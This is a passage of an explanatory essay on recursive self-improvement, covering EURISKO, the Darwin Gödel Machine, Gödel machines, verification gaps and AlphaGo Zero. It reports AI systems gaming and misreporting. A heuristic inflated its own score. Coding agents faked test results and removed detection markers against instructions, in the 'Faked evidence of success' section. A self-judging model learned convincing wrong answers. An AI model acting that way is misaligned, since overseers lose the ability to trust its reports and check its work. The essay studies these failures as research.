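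EURISKO could also edit some of the ordinary code it ran on. Lisp, the language Lenat used, has a test called EQUAL for whether two things have the same contents, and a faster one called EQ for whether they are the same object. EURISKO found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and went through its own code swapping one for the other. Most of these edits were useless or introduced bugs, but Lenat reports that a few improved the program. Changes to the code that controlled EURISKO's main loop always caused bugs.

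Some changes raised a heuristic's score, or "worth", without improving anything. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture. Lenat could not at first see why it scored so well. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he put in the ordinary code, so he eventually put a small part of the program where they could not edit it.

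### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 parameters, so nobody could go through the designs systematically. Battles took little tactical skill, and the better-designed fleet usually won.

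Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of twenty big ships. EURISKO then changed the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, compared the winner with the loser, and wrote rules that would have favoured the winner. Its first changes were random. Once it had found that fleets did better with more armour and with more and smaller ships, it used these rules to choose what to change next.

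After about 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. In a typical first exchange of fire, the opponent sank about 15 of them and lost 5 of its own 20. The fleet also included one tiny, agile ship. EURISKO had discovered the value of such a ship by accident, when a losing side's only survivor was a lifeboat that nothing could hit.

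The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its old design rules were useless by then, but a more general one, to choose a nearly extreme design, still worked. Both fleets exploited oddities in the game's rules. In the 1981 game, for example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit.

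Lenat did much of this work himself. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted the heuristics he thought invalid, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, while he caught errors that would have wasted an enormous amount of its time. The tournaments are good evidence that EURISKO could search for designs, but much weaker evidence that it could improve itself unaided, because Lenat did part of the evaluation.

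For decades, outsiders had to rely largely on Lenat's own papers for information about AM and EURISKO. White_Flame describes finding the source code in November 2023 in a public archive of Stanford's old files (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*), and seveno4 has since published a runnable copy (*EURISKO*).

### Why these programs worked and then ran dry

Lenat came to think that AM had succeeded partly by luck. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp that tested whether something was an example of the concept. To generalise "set of sets", the program could replace "set" with "list" in that code and get "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so small changes to short pieces of Lisp often produce new mathematical ideas.

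As the concepts got more complicated, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the small changes that had worked before rarely produced anything useful. Heuristics were a problem from the start. Each one consisted of two blocks of Lisp, an "if" and a "then", and many of the blocks were more than a page long. Edits to them almost always produced useless rules, or worse. Over six years Lenat broke the blocks up into slots with narrower purposes, such as one for what to print at the end, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. The same kinds of edit then began to produce good heuristics. EURISKO eventually defined new slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

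Lenat thought the most important thing for a proposer was a language in which small changes tend to make sense, even more important than finding new heuristics. The success rate doesn't have to be high. When EURISKO designed computer circuits, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, which Lenat considered a suitable rate for a program. A rate of one in a billion would have been hopeless in the 1980s, and at one in five nobody would need a program.

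Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO, found that a proposer must also be able to work on what it produces. AM got from lists to numbers by replacing every item in a list with the same symbol, so that all lists of five items became identical and could stand for the number five. (It was Lenat who saw that these were numbers and named them.) But the heuristic behind this step recognised only a few simple relations between lists and couldn't work on its own results, so AM used it only once. Haase argues that discovery halts when a program can't use its new concepts as material for the next round.

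EURISKO had similar trouble. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored the field too thoroughly, or that he had represented it too rigidly. In one run on Traveller, the program ran out of things to try. Lenat had to type in the concepts for each new field, and frustration with that work led him to his next project, Cyc, which aimed to give a program a large store of general knowledge.

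### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models already have much of this knowledge. A model trained on a lot of code can suggest the kind of edit a programmer would make, so a much larger share of its suggestions work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls models in this role "intelligent mutation operators".

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used language models to build a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwinian version tries changes out and keeps a growing archive of agents. The first agent in the archive is a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round then has four steps:

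1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code together with the log of a task it failed, its attempted solution and the results of the official tests. It chooses one improvement that should help with coding in general, and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The chosen agent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
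4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

In the first step, the chance of picking an agent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that the agent solves and $n$ is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine working offspring its weight is down to 0.05, and the system is about equally likely to pick either of them.

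Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two collections of programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best one solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. A leading human-designed agent using the same model solved 51% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini did the test tasks, the score rose from 14% to 38%. These figures come from samples of the tasks. On the full Polyglot collection, the best agent solved only 30.7%, probably because the system had picked it for its score on the sample.

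The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In that time, the system gave its agents ways to view part of a file, replace one passage without rewriting the rest, detect when a solution was empty or changed only the tests, and make several attempts and pick the best. These ideas are familiar to programmers, but a random search would be very unlikely to find them. To add the passage-replacing command, the agent had to write a new function and change the tool's description, list of commands, checks on file names and main function. Most of these edits would have been useless or harmful without the others.

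### What the self-editing contributed

A rising score doesn't show that the agents got better at improving themselves, because scores could also have risen if the original agent had made every edit and the better agents had only done the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran a version like that for comparison, along with two others that changed how the system used its archive.

| Version | Best score, SWE-bench | Best score, Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code, SWE-bench |
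|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |

The first agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks. From there, the version with a fixed editor gained 19 percentage points, and the full system gained 30. On Polyglot, the gains were 14 and 24 points. Most of the improvement therefore did not need agents that were better at editing agents. The rest is evidence of some recursive improvement, and the last column supports this, because the full system's agents less often broke the new agents they made.

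The strength of that evidence depends on how much the scores vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap there is unlikely to be luck. They report no repeat runs for SWE-bench. The full SWE-bench run also cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed editor, so it used more computing power.

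The archive made a bigger difference than the self-editing. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later agent, and the system made almost no progress. The archive let the system return to any earlier agent, or keep building on one that looked worse for the moment. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

### Faked evidence of success

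Sometimes the model wrote out a command and its results as ordinary text without running anything. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when none had run. The agent then read such logs and carried on as if its changes had passed, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine* by Sakana AI, which built the system with the University of British Columbia.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for another 150 rounds to see if it could stop the model from imitating tools instead of using them. Their code inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the model had faked a tool's output. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, after its lineage had tried strategies such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another got a perfect score after only two edits because it had removed the markers the detector relied on,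 against explicit instructions.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents because agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. They caught this case by reading the record of changes. As with H59, the edit raised the score without doing the work. A better proposer doesn't protect against this, since it will probably also be better at finding such edits.

### Where the breadth came from

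EURISKO is the closer of the two to a self-improving system with a narrow proposer. Its design suited many fields, but in each of them it had little knowledge beyond what Lenat had typed in. Its most general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, rarely produced anything useful, and specific rules usually did better. So some self-improvement is possible with narrow knowledge, at least when a person rejects the bad proposals. EURISKO later stalled, perhaps because a proposer needs broad knowledge to keep going. The limits of early 1980s computers, or a representation that took years to get right, might also explain it.

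The Darwin Gödel Machine went further without anyone choosing among its proposals, and it too improved only at writing code. This doesn't clearly show that recursive self-improvement can happen without general intelligence, because the system changed only its scaffold. The language models stayed as their developers had trained them, and the procedure for choosing parents was fixed. Those models had learned from an enormous range of text, and the proposer used that learning when it read a bug report in English, worked out from a log why an attempt had failed, or thought of a tool that programmers find useful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what the system can do.

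Zhang and colleagues also tried the best SWE-bench agent with other models. Replacing the original scaffold with this agent's raised the share of tasks solved from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. The larger gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the new scaffold let the model use abilities it already had. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, adding little more than one percentage point for each of two Claude models. They accept that better models may need less scaffolding on present tests, but expect some parts, such as external memory, to remain essential for harder work.

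Later systems follow a similar plan. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well each agent's whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. Other systems also let the agent rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself.

A self-editing agent can therefore do a narrow job while relying on the broad knowledge of its underlying model. This makes the Darwin Gödel Machine only weak evidence against the claim that self-improvement requires general intelligence. It isn't good evidence for the claim either, because Zhang and colleagues didn't try a model with narrower knowledge. Running the same process with a model that writes code equally well but knows little else would test the claim, but such a model may be hard to make. If Steinberg was right that describing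 a program takes arbitrary knowledge of the world, a model that could turn a bug report into a working change would need to have learned much more than code.

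## How a change is tested, and how broad the test must be

Most of a proposer's changes can be bad as long as the evaluator rejects them. But when good changes are rare, the evaluator has to be extremely accurate. Suppose one proposed change in 500 is an improvement, about the rate at which EURISKO found interesting circuits. Suppose also that the evaluator keeps every good change and only 1% of the bad ones. Out of 500 proposals, it keeps one good change and about five bad ones. The program will probably get worse, even though the evaluator judged 99% of the proposals correctly. If half the proposals were good, the same evaluator would keep a hundred good changes for every bad one.

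A system with no evaluator keeps every change its proposer generates. Harmless changes make it drift, and it gets worse if most changes are damaging, as most random edits to code are.

An evaluator can decide whether to accept a change by proof or by measurement. Proof would in principle rule out all bad changes, and one well-known design relies on proof alone.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. The initial program contains:

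- a problem solver that deals with the outside world, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm;
- a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever its makers know about the environment, and the goal;
- a proof searcher, which looks for proofs that follow from the axioms.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, and Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

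$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\, \sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env \right]$$

where

- $s$ is the state of the machine, including its program, and $Env$ is the state of its environment;
- $t$ is the present step and $T$ is the last one;
- $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$;
- $E_{\mu}$ is the expected value, given the probabilities $\mu$ that the axioms allow for how the environment will react.

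The proof searcher runs many short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each can write new code for the machine and build a proof about it line by line. A technique can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory currently contains, so every step is valid. If the last line states that switching to the new code at a given time has higher expected utility than keeping the old code, the machine switches.

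If the machine keeps its old code, it also keeps searching for other rewrites. A small improvement therefore fails the test if the machine would do better to wait for a larger one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and search method.

Some of these proofs could be short. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher, the machine only has to prove that the time saved is worth more than the time the edit takes. It doesn't have to calculate its exact lifetime reward with and without the change. The faster searcher then looks for the next proof, so the design allows for recursive self-improvement.

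### One design with a narrow or a general goal

This procedure does not depend on what the utility function rewards. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine receives a map of points joined by lines and has to find a short round trip through all of them before a deadline. Its only reward is 1 divided by the length of its best route. In another, it has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture as fast as it can. In a third, it controls a robot that must keep finding hidden fuel depots in a partly unknown world, and its reward grows the longer the robot survives, up to a hundred years.

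The route-finder would be a narrow system that improves itself, while the robot would need something much closer to general intelligence. Both have the same proof searcher and the same rule for accepting changes, but they differ in their goals and their axioms about the environment.

A Gödel machine can become narrower by improving itself. Schmidhuber notes that if the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. This is a counterexample to the claim that self-improvement always leads to general intelligence.

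It is a weaker counterexample to the necessity claim. The route-finder does only one job, but its proof searcher could in principle work on any problem stated in its logic, so one could argue that the design has general ability built in. It also exists only as a design.

### Why useful proofs are hard to get

The proof search in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes too long. Its initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques, giving a technique much less time for every extra instruction it contains. If the language has 10 instructions and the shortest working technique is 20 instructions long, the search could take around $10^{20}$ times as many steps as the technique itself. If the technique needs only 20 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 60,000 years to reach it. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own searcher, but it first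 has to find the proof for that speed-up.

Language models make the search much less of a problem, since they can write proofs as well as code. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that a model suggest changes to a system along with proofs, and that a small, trusted program check the proofs. In the paper's example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One change makes it treat a number in front of other numbers as multiplication, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24. The checker accepts this change because a proof shows that existing programs behave as before. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

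These proofs show that a change is harmless, but Schmidhuber asked for proof that it is an improvement. Somebody still has to decide whether the new kind of multiplication is worth having. For most changes that AI developers care about, nobody knows how to state the theorem to be proved. A new training method is better if the resulting network does better on real tasks, which depends on facts about the data and the world that no one has written down as axioms. A proof could use assumed probabilities for these facts, but it would then be only as reliable as those assumptions.

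Requiring proof also rules out some good changes, however fast the computer is. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a very simple measure of performance, any evaluator that relies on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many real improvements.

They also prove, more generally, that no program that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. A candidate could begin by running the evaluator on itself, then answer its task wrongly if the evaluator accepts it and correctly if the evaluator rejects it, so the evaluator would be mistaken either way. This holds even for a generally intelligent program, so a broader evaluator doesn't avoid the problem. But this is a worst case, and Moser and colleagues don't suggest that useful evaluators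 are impossible. The argument fails if the evaluator only has to judge what a program does within a time limit, because the candidate can't finish running the evaluator before its own time is up.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A machine that relies on proof has a further difficulty when the new version will also go on to act on proofs of its own. The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write $\Box P$ for "this system can prove $P$". The theorem states:

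$$\text{if the system can prove } \Box P \to P, \text{ then it can prove } P.$$

The statement $\Box P \to P$ means that if the system can prove $P$, then $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this statement only for a $P$ it can already prove. A consistent system therefore can't prove it for every $P$, as a general guarantee of its own reasoning, because it could then also prove "0 = 1".

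Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved an action safe, and it is considering handing over to a faster version of itself with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a better successor is meant to think of things the agent hasn't. It needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. The agent cannot accept that principle, because the two share their axioms. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

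Schmidhuber holds that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. The obstacle suggests that such a proof will be hard to find when the later rewrites depend on proofs the machine has yet to discover. According to *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, simple approaches in one logical model leave an agent unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites. Dropping the demand for justification leads instead to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever because it trusts its future self to do it.

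There are partial ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless chains of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. Another approach is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketch proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility would not prefer to modify themselves. One of these agents settles its whole plan in advance, so it never really has to trust a later decision. A proof for a more realistic agent assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption the three call "bold and unjustifiable". The results are also about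 agents that stay as they are, whereas an agent that expects to improve needs reasons to trust something better than itself.

The obstacle matters less to the link with general intelligence than its prominence in the theory suggests. It affects a route-finder and a robot equally if both rely on proof, and it doesn't arise for a system that tries out its successor and measures the results. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that working self-improving systems have given up the Gödel machine's guarantees and use benchmarks and statistical estimates instead.

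### The gap between generating and verifying

If an agent solves about half of its tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate is 16 percentage points on a 10-task test and half a point on a 10,000-task test. A system can detect large early gains with a short test, but it needs far more tasks to tell later, smaller gains from chance.

It also needs a way to mark the answers. Where there is no answer key, the model can mark its own work, and this can help if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity they could measure. A model produces many answers to each question, a verifier scores them, and the answers that score well become training data for the next version. The generation-verification gap is

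$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where

- $f$ is the model that generates the answers and $g$ is the model that verifies them, which may be the same one;
- $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers, for example the share that are correct;
- $\hat{u}_g$ is the score that the verifier gives each answer;
- $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest;
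- $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the same set of answers after this weighting.

Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and when it acts as a verifier of its own answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 45 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so 60% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 50% of all its answers. The gap is therefore 10 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gap of zero, and training on the answers it accepts teaches the model nothing about which answers are correct.

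The results of *Mind the Gap* are dated, since the models are from 2024 and earlier, but they show what the gap depends on. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one with nearly every method of verification. For the more reliable methods, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with the computing power used in training. When Song and colleagues varied the generator and the verifier separately, better verifiers widened the gap and better generators narrowed it, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for every model, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either.

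A few lines of code can check a finished four-by-four Sudoku grid without error, yet only the largest models could improve by checking their own grids. Qwen-2 72B, a large open model, solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the answers it approved were right. Smaller models in the same family did not improve. For this task, which has a fixed rule, a narrow program was a better evaluator than most of these broad models.

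Repeating the process brought little further improvement. On the mathematics questions, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. The models' answers also became less varied. The models did better than before when given only a few attempts at each question but worse when given many, possibly because they had failed to recognise rare correct answers and so had trained themselves not to produce them.

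### Models that reward themselves

Later work used a model's own verdicts directly as the reward in training, with good results on some tasks. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) trained models without reference solutions on Countdown puzzles, where the player has to reach a target number from a few given ones, and on integration problems from a university competition. When the model also wrote its own practice problems, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, improved by 8% and overtook GPT-4o on the integration tasks. These tasks suit the method because a Countdown answer can be checked by doing the arithmetic, and an integral by differentiating it.

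Other experiments began well and then deteriorated. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for giving consistent answers. At first it worked about as well as training with true answers, but models could then raise their reward by giving more consistent answers that were no more correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a model's answers to questions about each solution, such as whether it was correct. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell sharply, while the reward kept rising. Including true answers for 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse.

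### Scores that rise while performance doesn't

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows in detail how this goes wrong. Qwen3 4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou kept a separate answer key that was hidden from the judge and not used in training. Zhou also made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, to keep its accuracy low.

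| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |

The model had learned to produce wrong answers that looked right. Those that passed were well formed and on average shorter than before, so they didn't rely on superficial tricks. A panel of three other judge models from different developers still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the true answer, with everything else the same, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate didn't inflate.

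The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer as part of its check, but only about 1% when made to commit first. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. Here it could solve about 93% of the problems that the model in training had got wrong, because the suppressed format had held the model well below its real ability. A system already performing at its limit would not have this unused ability.

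Zhou's low-accuracy setup was artificial. When the model could reason normally, it got 84% of answers right, and its pass rate differed from its actual accuracy by only about nine points. That gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Self-judging is therefore safest on tasks a model has nearly mastered and riskiest on tasks it mostly fails, which are the ones a new capability would have to come from.

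A score can mislead even when nothing is exploiting the evaluator. Moser and colleagues give an example, shown here with 20 tasks. The first program solves all 20, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task to score a point, but leaves it unable to solve another task that was still too slow to count. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. An evaluator that applied the test perfectly would have accepted every update. Occasionally running the test with a longer time limit would have revealed the loss.

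The Darwin Gödel Machine's faked test results were a similar failure. As a system gets better at proposing changes, its evaluator has to improve along with it.

### How broad the test has to be

A system that only has to improve at one thing needs only a test of that thing. The final position in a game of Go shows who won, and a stopwatch shows which of two programs is faster. Neither test requires general intelligence, so for narrow gains, the need for an evaluator is no reason to think that self-improvement requires it.

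It is less clear what counts as an improvement in a general system. Yampolskiy points out that a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. If a new version solves 5% more programming problems but translates 3% worse, whether to keep it depends on how much each ability matters, which no test of either ability can show. Legg and Hutter's measure gives every task a weight, but the measure can't be computed. In practice, developers choose the tasks and weights themselves.

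A large collection of narrow tests can support broad gains even if each test is simple. But an ability that nobody thought to include can decline unnoticed, like the slow tasks in Moser and colleagues' example. The approach also works only for tasks that a program can mark. Deciding whether an explanation is clear or a research question is worth a year's work takes judgement and knowledge of the subject.

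Language models are broad enough to attempt such judgements, but Zhou's results show that training against those judgements easily goes wrong. Combining them with narrow tests helps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions, uses a model as judge and adds right-or-wrong checks wherever a program can establish the true result. Part of the reward then doesn't depend on the judge, so the model can't increase that part by praising its own output.

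A system that improves itself doesn't need broad competence if people write the tests or judge the results. Moser and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply to an evaluator that consults a person. A fairly narrow program could therefore help make a general one, with people deciding what counts as better. A system that had to make such decisions alone, across many kinds of task, would need broad competence.

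Tests of recursive self-improvement must also measure a system's ability to produce better successors. Scores on ordinary tasks are an imperfect guide to this ability. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark performance and their potential for further self-improvement. Their system judges an agent by its descendants, which measures the ability more directly but takes longer because it requires building and testing the descendants first.

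## Where a new capability comes from

An evaluator can select the best of the proposed changes, but it can't add an ability that none of them contains. When a self-improving system gains a new ability, its makers may have built it in or taught it by giving the system examples of good work to copy. A system can also gain an ability without either, as a Go program did in 2017.

### AlphaGo Zero

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

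The program combines a neural network with a tree search. The network reads the position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with a forecast of who will win. The search uses the network to look ahead. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, and at every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

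where

- $s$ is the position and $a$ is the move;
- $Q(s,a)$ is the average forecast over the simulations that have gone through this move;
- $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gave the move;
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and the sum counts the tries of all moves from this position;
- $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

At first the search mostly tries moves that the network rates highly. Each try shrinks the second part of the formula for that move, so the search keeps trying a move only if it keeps leading to good positions. The program then chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

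Those counts also become the training data. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 2%, but the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 50%. It also pushes the forecast towards the actual result of the game. Both goals are part of the quantity that training reduces:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + k \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

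Here $z$ is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's forecast of $z$, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ are the move probabilities from the search and the network, respectively. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small, and the constant $k$ sets how strongly it does so.

A new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them. An equally strong network would rarely do this by luck, since the standard error over 400 games between equal players is 2.5 percentage points.

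DeepMind trained the program twice, from scratch each time:

| Network | Training | Games against itself | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| Larger | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The shorter run averaged about 19 games a second. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

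During training, AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer others that were previously unknown. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a long capturing sequence, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only much later in its training. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. This network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

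People neither taught the program these strategies nor built them in. Silver and colleagues list everything about Go that it started with: the rules, a way of scoring, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. People did supply much more about learning, since they designed the network, the search and the training method.

### Why it stayed with Go

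Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. That can be only part of the explanation, because AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method but began with human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. Learning from human games first doesn't have to limit a program to human-level play if enough self-play follows.

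Both programs practised under unusually good conditions. The rules let them simulate any line of play exactly and with little computation, and the final score determined the winner. Their opponent was always about as strong as they were. The search also kept finding better moves than the network did alone. At the end of the longer run, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

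The same arrangement confined the program to Go. Its network could read only Go positions and produce only a move and a forecast. More practice couldn't teach it to answer a question in English, because it had no way to receive the question. People had to replace the rules, the scoring and the board layout before it could play even a different board game.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go with one general method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network was narrower than the method that produced it. A system therefore doesn't need general intelligence to acquire an ability that no person had, though whether a gain in one domain can spread to others is a separate question.

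### Mahoney's limit

The computer scientist Matthew Mahoney argued that a program that improves itself without outside help can gain very little. As Yampolskiy reports, Mahoney represents a goal as a function that scores a program's output. One program improves on another if it eventually scores higher and stays ahead. He defines a recursively self-improving program as one that prints an improved successor, which prints another, and so on forever.

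Suppose that these programs are deterministic and receive nothing from outside. Anyone who has the first one can then recreate the $n$th by running the first, running what it prints, and repeating. A full description of the $n$th program therefore needs only the first program, the number $n$ and a short instruction to repeat. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something,

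$$K(P_n) \leq K(P_1) + K(n) + c$$

where $P_1$ and $P_n$ are the first and $n$th programs and $c$ is the fixed length of the instruction. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a smaller number to mark where it ends. A million rewrites therefore add about 20 bits to the bound, and a trillion add about 40, or five characters of ordinary text. If a program's knowledge can't exceed its complexity, it barely learns anything.

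Some people have gone further and claimed that no machine can output a machine more complex than itself. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a simple counterexample from Peter de Blanc, in which a machine makes copies of itself and adds one to the model number on each copy. Its descendants include infinitely many different machines, and only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first, so some descendants must be more complex. But the billionth model is no better than the first because it only has a longer number, which is the kind of growth that Mahoney's limit allows.

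The proof is sound, but it applies only to systems that use no external information beyond what they had at the start. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a mailing-list message in which Mahoney said this was what he meant by recursive self-improvement, and that he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution for this reason. His limit therefore doesn't cover a system that reads new documents, runs experiments or gets results back from its users.

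### How a short program can become a champion

AlphaGo Zero is a harder case for Mahoney because it is nearly closed. If its makers had fixed the random seed and the order of calculations, the training run would have been a deterministic program, and the trained network would have had a description hardly longer than the code that produced it. The untrained and trained networks would then have had almost the same Kolmogorov complexity.

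The limit holds, but a program can still go from random moves to beating everyone alive, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. The short description of the champion is no help in a match until someone has run the computation for weeks.

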